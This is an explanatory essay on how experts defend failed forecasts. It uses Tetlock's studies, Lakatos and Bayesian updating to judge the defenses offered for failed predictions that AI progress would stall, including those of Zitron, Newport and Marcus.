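# How failed forecasts of AI stagnation are defended, and which defenses are fair

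## What do experts say when their forecasts fail?

A belief-system defense is an explanation of a failed forecast that leaves the belief behind the forecast intact. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent most of two decades collecting political experts' predictions and studying how they interpreted the results. Suppose an economist forecasts a recession this year, the economy grows, and the economist says the recession will come next year instead. That answer is a belief-system defense, but it may also be true, since the term covers good explanations as well as bad ones.

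Replies of this kind are now common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). For years, researchers and commentators have made stall forecasts, meaning forecasts that progress in AI capabilities, either overall or from a named method, will stop or slow sharply. Some came true, but others failed publicly, and the forecasters often had an explanation ready. To judge these explanations, it helps to know how experts in general respond when their forecasts fail. Tetlock's work is the obvious place to start because he recorded the forecasts before asking anyone to explain them.

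### Three countries

Tetlock's interest in the subject began with the Cold War. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock (2007) described how American political advisers had misread the 1980s. Liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union fell apart, which fitted neither view, and both camps found ways to explain their wrong predictions. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people keep their beliefs whatever happens.

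Tetlock tested that impression in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. (A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. A close-call counterfactual adds that it very nearly did.) Study 2 used specialists' forecasts about whether the Communist Party would keep power in the Soviet Union, whether white minority rule would last in South Africa, and whether Quebec would secede from Canada. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock interviewed the specialists again and had them rate, on 9-point scales, how far they agreed with various statements about what had happened. These included statements that a different outcome had almost come about and that the outcome they had predicted was still on its way. The specialists also rated their confidence in their own understanding of the situation.

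The design is useful because the specialists who had been right answered the same questions as the specialists who had been wrong. A high rating from someone who missed the collapse proves little by itself, since plenty of sensible people think that Soviet history could have gone another way. A gap between the two groups is much harder to excuse, because how close the Communist Party came to surviving can't depend on what anyone had predicted.

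For the Soviet Union the gap was large. Mean agreement that another outcome almost happened was 7.0 among the 27 specialists whose forecasts were inaccurate, above the midpoint of the scale, and 4.1 among the 11 accurate ones, below it. The first group could have been thinking of August 1991, when hard-line Communists tried to depose Gorbachev and the coup failed within three days. Anyone who had expected the Party to survive could say that more competent plotters would have won.

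Having said that, a person has little reason to revise anything, and the confidence ratings look the way one would expect if that is what happened. The two groups ended almost equally confident in their understanding, with means of 6.5 and 6.8. Specialists who had got the biggest political event of their careers wrong were about as sure of their grasp of the subject as the ones who had got it right. (Equal confidence at the end isn't proof that nobody learned anything, since the groups might have started out further apart. But it's not what one would hope to see.)

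The gap of 2.9 points may overstate the losers' self-deception, because the winners had a motive to deceive themselves too. Someone who predicted the collapse has reason to think that it was coming anyway and that the coup never stood a chance. Study 1 of the same paper found that experts rejected claims of a close call in the past when the close call threatened their preferred account of history. Tetlock called this the "I was not almost wrong" defense. Politics also affects beliefs about what might have been. Bryan Caplan's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, which summarizes a 1999 article by Tetlock on the same research, highlights that liberals thought relatively minor events could have made the Soviet Union a lot better. So at least one group's ratings in the 1998 study were off, and probably both groups' were, but we can't tell by how much because nobody knows the true odds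 that the coup would succeed.

The high rating may also have a more innocent explanation. Knowing how strong the hard-liners were might have led a specialist both to predict that the Party would survive and to think afterwards that the coup had come close to succeeding. In that case the rating was part of the specialist's original view rather than something made up later to save face.

The timing defense ("I was only off on timing", meaning the predicted event is still coming) was strong among specialists who had been wrong about Canada but absent among those who had been wrong about South Africa. The most likely reason is that Quebec can secede in any future year, so a forecaster who is willing to wait never has to concede that a forecast of secession has failed. White minority rule ended with the election of 1994, and nobody who had expected it to last could claim to be wrong only about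 timing. Whether forecasters can use the timing defense seems to depend at least as much on the kind of forecast as on their character. A forecast that AI progress will stall is like the Quebec forecast, since progress can always stall later.

In the referendum of October 1995, Quebec voted to stay in Canada by about 50.6% to 49.4%. Almost everyone in Tetlock's sample called the vote close, whether or not they had predicted the result correctly. The public record of the margin left little room to disagree about that. The Soviet coup had no vote count, so specialists had to judge how resolute a few generals might have been, and they divided according to their earlier predictions.

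### Seven replies

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the book that brought this research together, has a fuller catalogue in its fourth chapter. Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* counts seven defenses. All of them are familiar from ordinary political argument:

- The forecast never got a proper test. Political forecasts are mostly conditional (if the government does this, that will follow), so a forecaster can answer that the condition went unmet. Some economists who had expected rapid market reform to revive Russia in the 1990s, and then watched output fall for years, said that Moscow had never really carried the reform out.
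- Something improbable came in from outside. A person who thought in 1993 that the Oslo accords would bring peace between Israel and the Palestinians can point to the assassination of the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in 1995.
- It almost happened. This is the close-call defense, "I was almost right". Winston Churchill used it about Gallipoli, the disastrous campaign to knock the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War. He insisted that the plan had nearly worked, and some historians agree with him.
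- It hasn't happened yet. This is the timing defense, and Tetlock heard it from experts on the Iraq War, who said that events would prove them right later.
- Nobody could have known. An analyst who wrote confidently in 1988 about the durability of Soviet rule might conclude by 1992 that politics is too chaotic for anyone to predict.
- It was the right mistake. The forecaster admits the error and says that an error in the other direction would have been worse. Tetlock heard this about Iraq too. A supporter of the invasion could argue that it was safer to overestimate Saddam Hussein's weapons than to underestimate them.
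- It was bad luck. On the eve of the US presidential election of 2016 the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning. She lost, and the site could fairly answer that events with a 29% chance happen all the time.

Unmet conditions and outside shocks are hard to tell apart in practice. If a government abandons a reform halfway because of a banking crisis, for example, that could count as either. Either one supports a changed-conditions defense, the claim that the forecast would have held if a condition it rested on had not changed.

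The replies also differ a good deal in what they concede. Forecasters who plead bad luck, or say they made the right mistake, accept that the predicted event didn't happen and won't count it later as a success. Those who plead timing haven't really accepted the miss. Those who say nobody could have known concede the most, though they don't always seem to notice. If nobody could have predicted the future of Soviet politics, the forecaster couldn't have either, and there is no reason to listen to their next forecast. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, found it somewhat amusing that forecasters in the book who had thought well of their own abilities at the start sounded by the end like radical sceptics about forecasting.

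An expert whose forecast fails can blame bad luck, and no single failure can refute that unless the expert claimed certainty. The excuse can be checked over many forecasts, because events that experts rate at 90% should happen about nine times in ten. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when political experts are 90% confident that something will happen, it happens about 70% of the time. Any one expert may have been unlucky once, but the experts as a group were overconfident, and overconfidence must explain some of the failures they blamed on luck.

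Some forecasters never need any of the seven defenses, because they word their forecasts so that no event could count against them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives the example of a prediction that, all else equal, a certain path might lead to a certain outcome. Outside a laboratory all else is never equal, so the condition always fails. And "might" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. Tetlock avoided this problem by making his experts put numbers on defined outcomes. Public commentators on politics or AI seldom do this unless pressed.

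### Foxes, hedgehogs and the arithmetic of changing one's mind

The study behind the book was far bigger than the one on three countries. By the time of his 2007 talk, Tetlock had followed 284 experts through 28,000 forecasts. Collins explains that each expert got a question with three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, holding its position or losing power, and divided ten points among them according to how likely each one seemed. Tetlock then scored the answers on two measures. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, things rated at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. A forecaster who never strongly favors any outcome can be perfectly calibrated but discriminate hardly at all.

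The experts barely beat a "chimp" that assigns equal probability to each of three outcomes, though they comfortably beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. They lost to simple rules that extrapolate from the recent past. LeCompte reports that one reason was that experts overestimated the probability of change.

Years of experience, political leaning, and optimism or pessimism made no difference to accuracy. Only style of thinking mattered consistently. Tetlock described it with a line from the Greek poet Archilochus that Isaiah Berlin had made famous: "the fox knows many things, the hedgehog one great thing." Hedgehogs reason from one big idea and extend it confidently to new subjects, while foxes combine many ideas, distrust grand theories and adjust their views as events unfold. Most people fall somewhere between the two. Foxes forecast better on both measures, and hedgehogs did especially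 badly on long-range questions.

The labels apply regardless of which position a person takes on a subject. Someone convinced that neural networks can never reason is thinking like a hedgehog, and so is someone convinced that bigger networks will solve everything.

For belief-system defenses the important result concerns what foxes and hedgehogs did after a surprise. To say that someone changed their mind too little, one needs a standard for how much would have been enough, and Tetlock used Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It works on odds:

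odds after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if the belief is true ÷ probability of the event if the belief is false)

Tetlock had each expert commit in advance to three probabilities: that their own view of the situation was correct, that the outcome would occur if that view was correct, and that it would occur if a rival view was correct. He called these commitments reputational bets. Once the outcome was known, he could use the expert's own numbers to calculate how confident they should now be in their view, and compare that with how confident they said they were.

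An imaginary specialist in 1988 is 80% sure that the Soviet system is basically stable. She gives the Communist Party a 90% chance of keeping power for the next five years if the system is stable, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The Party then loses power within the five years. That outcome had a 10% chance if the system was stable and a 60% chance if it wasn't, so her odds on stability should fall by a factor of six, from 4:1 to 2:3, and her confidence should drop from 80% to 40%.

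According to both LeCompte and Collins, surprised foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, and surprised hedgehogs by 19%. Our specialist would end at about 56% if she revised like the average fox and at about 72% if she revised like the average hedgehog. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

LeCompte also gives the figures for forecasts that came true, and these make the comparison more interesting. After a success foxes moved 60% of the required distance and hedgehogs 80%. Foxes, then, were sluggish in both directions and about equally so. Hedgehogs were quick to take credit and slow to take blame. Here is what those percentages would do to the imaginary specialist, including the case where she makes two such forecasts with the same probabilities, and the first succeeds and the second fails:

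| How she revises | Confidence at the start | After one miss | After one success | After a success, then a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 80% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Like the average fox | 80% | 56% | 86% | 65% |
| Like the average hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 88% | 82% |

After one success and one failure, the hedgehog is slightly more confident in her theory than when she began, although by her own numbers her confidence should have fallen by 20 points. She accepted the success at nearly full value and found a reason to discount the failure, and neither judgment need look outrageous. If she keeps doing this through a long career, a middling record can leave her very confident.

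Belief-system defenses would produce this pattern, since people use them after a miss and rarely after a success. Few forecasters say they were right only because of an improbable shock. LeCompte notes that hedgehogs relied on the defenses more heavily than foxes did to explain serious mistakes. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show which way the causation runs. A good excuse may keep confidence high, or people who would have stayed confident anyway may look for an excuse when an interviewer asks.

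Many experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and recalled their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. Hedgehogs did more of both. Collins, summarizing Tetlock, says it's hard to persuade people that they got it wrong if they think they got it right. He also reports that experts commonly asked Tetlock not to hold a near miss against them, but almost none asked him to treat other people's failed predictions the same way.

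Hedgehogs do sometimes predict remote events that hardly anyone else sees coming. In a talk, Tetlock credited them with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the bursting of the internet bubble. But they also wrongly predicted many other remote events, including a global depression and a nuclear attack by a developing country. Their errors partly cancel out, and Collins reports that the average of all hedgehog forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all fox forecasts and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs.

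Foxes can be too easy to persuade. In one exercise, Tetlock broke the question of whether Canada would split up into many detailed scenarios (separatists win an election, a referendum passes, the economy slumps) and had experts put a probability on each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 for foxes, because each story seemed plausible while they were thinking about it. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Being willing to imagine other outcomes is good up to a point, but an expert who drops a sound theory at every surprise is also making a mistake.

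### When the excuse is true

Tetlock warned against treating belief-system defenses as a sign of irrationality, and in the 1998 paper he took seriously the possibility that the experts who used them were justified. The Soviet coup may have nearly succeeded. Some shocks are improbable, and some predicted events arrive late. His 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* distinguishes three questions: how often experts who get it wrong fall back on these defenses, how well the defenses protect their confidence, and whether the defenses are rational. His data bear mainly on the first two. Deciding whether a given defense is rational requires examining the case itself, which is hard in politics because, as he said in his talk, "there are no control groups in history."

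This worry applies to the updating results too, though less than to the ratings of close calls, because Tetlock judged the experts against their own numbers. An expert who learns that a forecast failed because of a freak assassination has learned something the original bet didn't account for, and might reasonably update less than the formula requires. But such cases don't easily explain why hedgehogs needed this leeway so much more than foxes did, or why hedgehogs made most of the required update whenever events favored their view.

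The samples in the 1998 study were small, but the evidence that the two Soviet groups disagreed about the close call is still fairly strong. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of two points, which is plausible on a 9-point scale, the 2.9-point gap between the groups would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance even with 11 people in one of the groups. The evidence that the groups were equally confident afterwards is weak. On the same assumption, the measured difference of 0.3 points is compatible with a true difference of a point or more in either direction.

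This evidence also relies on experts' self-reports, given in response to statements that Tetlock supplied. Agreeing with a ready-made excuse on a rating scale is easier than thinking of one, so the ratings may overstate how often experts would defend themselves unprompted. Other features of the research probably made it understate this. Collins points out that the participants were filling in a survey, perhaps often without much thought, with no serious stakes and no public shaming if they were wrong. A scientist who has told newspapers that a technology will soon stop improving has a reputation to protect, and so has more reason to defend the forecast.

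These people were forecasting events such as elections and coups, not technology. Such events mostly have a date and an agreed result, yet LeCompte reports that both foxes and hedgehogs sometimes disputed whether events had confirmed or refuted a forecast. With AI, people often don't agree on what would count as a stall, and few of those predicting one have written down a probability. Without that probability, nobody can work out how much they should have changed their minds.

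## Which forecasts of AI stagnation have failed?

Forecasts that AI models would stop getting better in 2024 or 2025 have failed. Forecasts that one method of improving them was nearing its limits were more accurate, at least for a while. Many forecasts about the finances of AI companies can't be judged yet. People often treat these three kinds of forecast as one, which makes it hard to tell later who was wrong about what.

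### What a stall forecast has to say

A forecast of AI stagnation can fail only if it specifies what will stop improving, how to measure it, and by when. A hypothetical example is "no AI model will solve half of FrontierMath Tier 4 before 2027". Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, so the forecast would have been wrong.

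"AI is hitting a wall" has none of the three parts. It could be about chatbots or all of AI, and progress could stall next month or in 2040.

The choice of measure matters because AI improves unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who said in 2025 that "AI" would stall was wrong about coding and mathematics, and will probably defend the forecast by pointing to tasks that call for judgment.

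A forecast of stagnation is also easier to judge if the forecaster says why progress will stop. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports Jakub Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to coordinate an AI slowdown. If companies agreed to slow down and capabilities levelled off, everyone who had predicted a stall could claim success, including people who had expected technical limits to cause it.

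Forecasts of stagnation also differ in what they are about. A capability forecast concerns what models can do. A forecast about a method concerns one way of improving them, such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. A financial forecast concerns revenues, share prices and bankruptcies. Each can fail while the others hold. For instance, Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector. That could be true even if models had improved enormously, since a company can buy a very capable model without knowing how to use it. Stanford's AI100 report, which Constantin (2026) covered in November in *Stanford AI100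 report*, claims that scaling is hitting limits, which is about a method, and that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is about money. Neither claim means that models have stopped improving.

### Zitron's predictions and Luu's audit

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. In 2024 he wrote that generative AI was "reaching the upper limits" of what it could do and how accurate it could be, and that waiting a year wouldn't truly fix AI video. Simianwords, a critic on the programmers' forum Hacker News, posted a collection that includes both statements. Zitron gave no measure or date for the first claim, but he said the limit was close, so a large improvement over the following two years counts against it.

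The most careful check of Zitron's record is Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu, a programmer, had seen a much less careful list of Zitron's failed predictions on a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts and wondered whether it was fair. To make a new list, Luu asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts and threw out the predictions ChatGPT had misrepresented. Most of those errors would have counted against Zitron.

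Luu scored only predictions that had already come due. That excluded Zitron's claim that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) will never happen, since that claim has no due date. Luu also dropped predictions that could hardly be wrong. For example, Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The Reddit list counted this as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu gave Zitron neither credit nor blame, because a company that spends more than it earns has to either raise money or collapse.

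Dropping the safe predictions from Zitron's record is fair because they can hide a bad miss. The Brier score, a standard grade for forecasts, is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Suppose a pundit makes a single forecast, at 99%, and it fails. The score is 0.98, where the worst possible is 1. If the pundit adds 99 safe predictions at 99.9% and they all come true, the average falls to about 0.01, which looks excellent but doesn't show whether to trust the pundit on a question that was ever in doubt.

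These are some of the predictions Luu discusses. The bubble prediction comes from the excerpts in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026).

| What Zitron predicted | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) won't get any better, which caps performance at 2024 levels | Capabilities | Models kept improving |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini models by the end of the year is absurd | Business | Gemini reached 750 million |
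| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, will sell at a fire-sale price, and even $10 billion isn't plausible | Finances | It sold for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble will pop by the second quarter of 2026 | Finances | The quarter passed without a crash |

Only the first of these is a forecast of stagnation. The rest are embarrassing, but someone could get all of them wrong and still be right that the technology had peaked. Conversely, Luu says that if OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt tomorrow, that would change who makes money from AI, but the models would still exist.

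The audit also leaves out Zitron's statements about the past and present. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu points out that together these statements imply that AI could do no more in January 2026 than in December 2023. Luu allows that Zitron may have been speaking loosely, and that "no change" can mean "not much change", but doesn't think this justifies the claim, given how much happened in those three years. Leaving these statements out makes sense in an audit of predictions. It's also generous to Zitron, because they are the easiest of his claims to check, and could be checked as soon as he made them.

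There are reasons both to trust Luu's audit and to be cautious about it. Luu gives an unusually full account of the relevant interests: index funds, some early-stage investments with less AI in them than average, and a failed phone interview at an AI lab years ago. Luu wrote in 2015 that people were underestimating AI's ability to replace workers, and in 2022 reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including the AI optimist Ray Kurzweil, and found most of them wrong. Luu has therefore graded optimists harshly as well as sceptics. On the other hand, Luu scored the claims alone, plainly can't stand Zitron's writing, and expects the audit to contain several errors. A reader has already found that a prediction Luu took to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

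I would discount the probabilities that the audit assigns to Zitron's predictions. Zitron doesn't give any, so Luu infers them from his tone, and reads some predictions as 99.9999% certain or higher. Zitron was being rude when he wrote that someone at Google deserved to be fired over the Gemini target, and it's hard to infer a probability from rudeness. The verdict on capabilities doesn't depend on these probabilities, though.

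Luu reports that in mid-2026 Zitron admitted to limited improvement in AI. When discussing when the bubble would pop, Luu adds, Zitron said it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction. After that Zitron made fewer dated predictions, so there was less to check. In June 2026 he published an article titled *AI Is Slowing Down*.

### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. Later that month, the public radio station NSPR (2025) aired an interview with a portentous introduction about whether AI had hit a ceiling, and the host then said that ChatGPT had written the introduction.

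His guest was Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who had just made the most developed case for a plateau. Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, an article for *The New Yorker*, argued roughly as follows:

- GPT-3 and GPT-4 were so much better than their predecessors because OpenAI had scaled up pretraining, using bigger models and more text.
- By late 2024 that was bringing smaller gains. (The press reports behind this point mostly concerned Orion, an OpenAI model that improved on GPT-4 by less than the company had hoped.)
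- Companies therefore turned to post-training, which refines a model that has already been through pretraining. One such technique is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.
- Post-training brings narrower gains. Newport compared it to souping up a car: a mechanic can improve a Camry but can't turn it into a Ferrari.
- So AI tools will probably make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years.

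It seems fair to hold Newport to this forecast. He could say that he was only exploring a possibility, because the article's title is a question and the forecast begins with an "if". But on his own website, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he told readers that the article contained a concrete prediction, and asked whether current AI was about as good as it was going to be "for a while".

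That same August, however, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of the tasks that models could complete on METR's tests had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Task length grows more than sixfold in a year at the 2025 rate, compared with a bit more than threefold at the long-run rate.

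Greenblatt was no more dazzled by GPT-5 than Newport was. He had thought there were decent arguments for even faster progress in 2025, and he agreed that there had been no very large jumps. They differed over what to make of that. If a company releases a slightly better model every couple of months, no single release will feel like GPT-4 did, and the total improvement can still be bigger. (Luu, incidentally, thinks METR's benchmark isn't meaningful, and still finds the improvement since 2023 obvious.)

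Later measurements went against Newport more decisively, and I don't think the progress they show can be called gradual. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, starting a month before his article. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

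I think Newport's mistake was to infer limits on capabilities from limits on the training method. His description of pretraining was reasonable in August 2025, but it has since become outdated. From figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, METR calculated that the errors OpenAI's models made in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The test used OpenAI's own code, and size alone probably doesn't explain the change, since the usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Even if pretraining had stayed stuck, it wouldn't have followed that post-training could make only minor improvements. Reinforcement learning drove large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

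Other parts of the article have held up better. Newport called the gains from post-training narrow, and METR's results on judgment give him some support. He expected programming to change dramatically, which isn't a forecast of stagnation. He also thought AI might not massively disrupt the job market in the next few years, and those years aren't over. Zitron gave the article's least promising number when he told Newport that generative AI was a $50 billion market, not a trillion-dollar one. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus agreed, but said it might reach $100 billion. simianwords has since put Anthropic's revenue alone at $40 billion a year.

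Newport is still sceptical of what AI companies say about themselves. In June 2026 he wrote a *New York Times* opinion piece about *When A.I. Builds Itself*, an Anthropic report on AI that might design its own successors. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recommended the piece and recalled that he had suggested Anthropic had earned a Nobel Prize in marketing. Marcus had called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In April 2026 he described Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as the biggest advance in AI since the large language model, according to a profile page titled *gary marcus*.

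### Correcting for selection

Critics remember Zitron and Newport because they were prominent and their claims turned out to be so badly timed, so the two aren't a random sample of people who doubted AI. A list of famous failed forecasts is enough to establish that some forecasts of a stall were wrong, but not to estimate how often sceptics are wrong.

Marcus is a useful test because he has written so much and someone has tried to score all of it. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the developer davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and scored them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he pointed to specific technical faults.

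AI models did the scoring, and no human verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage, davegoldblatt explained that Claude had judged all 2,218 claims without recording its reasons or sources. ChatGPT ran a separate check by theme, using AI companies' own documentation. When another commenter asked why a claim about Tesla had counted as supported, davegoldblatt conceded that the dataset contained no explanation beyond Claude's verdict and called the project closer to a first draft. The scoring could be biased in either direction, because Claude might favor the industry that built it or agree too readily with claims that sound sensible.

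Some of the supported claims are also very safe, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Like the pundit's 99 safe remarks, enough of these claims will raise any average, no matter how the risky ones turned out.

The breakdown by topic is more informative than the total. Claude rated 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucinations as supported, and 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The evidence was strongest against his claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, a phrase from the title of an essay he published in 2022, and davegoldblatt says that Marcus made more of these claims as the evidence against them grew. Marcus can therefore have a good record overall and a bad one on stalling. The total is a poor defense of his stall forecasts because it includes his better-supported claims about security holes and made-up facts.

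Sceptics were not the only people to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he might be expected to like this conclusion, though he says he also underestimated progress.

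By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* checked forecasts about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025, and most of them had overestimated AI. Its author warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who think AI will soon be impressive. The periods also differ, because Todd's 18 months run well into 2026.

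## What makes a defense of a failed forecast fair?

A defense of a failed forecast is fair when the forecaster blames an assumption that was always open to doubt and becomes less confident. Even if each such defense is reasonable on its own, a series of them usually isn't.

### Why a failure doesn't show what was wrong

A checkable forecast needs more than a general belief. Newport's core claim, the general belief behind his forecast, was that pretraining was bringing smaller and smaller gains. To forecast gradual progress, he also needed auxiliary assumptions, the premises that connect a core claim to something people can check. One was that post-training would bring only modest improvements. The forecast's failure meant that he had been wrong about something, but not necessarily about pretraining.

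Philosophers call this problem the Duhem–Quine thesis. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis by itself, only a group of them. If the result contradicts the prediction, at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that the group includes everything we believe, even mathematics and logic.

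Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses two stories about planets to show how much can depend on the choice. For decades after its discovery in 1781, Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the mismatch, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there is no such planet. The fault this time was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

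Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, so nobody could have told the good excuse from the bad one by its form. But both excuses gave astronomers something to look for.

### Excuses that lead somewhere

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a theory of good and bad science on this difference. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), a radio talk, describes scientific theories as having a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, scientists usually change something in the belt and keep the core. Lakatos didn't object to that, because he thought every theory always faces facts it can't explain.

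The fairness of a defense depends on whether its changes to the theory lead to new knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if each revised theory predicts something new and unexpected and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise the series is degenerating. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, while the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first.

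Lakatos's example of a degenerating series was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers under capitalism would become poorer, and when living standards rose, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. They had also predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained that too. Lakatos complained that they "cooked up" such explanations "after the event" and had never successfully predicted anything surprising.

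On this view, a new prediction earns little credit if everyone else would have made it too. Suppose a sceptic wrongly forecasts that AI progress will stall, then predicts that the next model will still make factual errors. Most enthusiasts would agree with the new prediction. If the sceptic instead predicts that the next model will score below 20% on a named test where enthusiasts expect 60%, the result will help us judge between their views.

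Lakatos was lenient about how long a theory may take to succeed, and astronomy gives him some support. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly against more distant ones during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but the shift is so small that astronomers looking for it didn't detect it until 1838. Copernicans who had blamed their instruments were right, though unlike most failed forecasters, they could point to many other successes in the meantime. Lakatos concluded that it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating theory and try to revive it, as long as its supporters keep the record of its failures public.

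That leniency makes his criterion hard to use on a forecaster who has just been wrong, because anyone can say that their successes are still to come. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that Lakatos conceded scientists could defend any hard core "progressively" if they blamed suitable auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos also offered no way to work out how much confidence a forecaster should lose after one failure, or after three.

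### How much confidence a failure should cost

Bayes' rule can supply the missing amount. Imagine a forecaster who is 90% sure of the core claim that current AI methods are near their limit. She is also 60% sure of an auxiliary assumption, that nobody will find a better method in the next two years, and she treats the two questions as independent. She forecasts a stall. The probability that AI keeps progressing anyway is:

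- 5% if the core claim and the auxiliary assumption are both true
- 50% if the core claim is true but the auxiliary assumption is false
- 80% if the core claim is false

AI keeps progressing. If the core claim is true, the probability of that was 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23. If it is false, the probability was 0.80. She should multiply her 9 to 1 odds on the core claim by 0.23 ÷ 0.80, which gives about 2.6 to 1. Her confidence in the core claim falls from 90% to 72%, and her confidence in the auxiliary assumption falls much further, from 60% to 26%.

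So she can fairly say that the forecast probably failed because the auxiliary assumption was false, and that she still believes the core claim. But suppose she then adopts a new auxiliary assumption, such as that companies will run short of computer chips, and forecasts a stall for the next two years. She is also 60% sure of this assumption, and the other probabilities stay the same. If that forecast fails, her confidence in the core claim should drop to 43%. If she makes a third forecast with another new assumption and it fails too, her confidence should drop to 18%.

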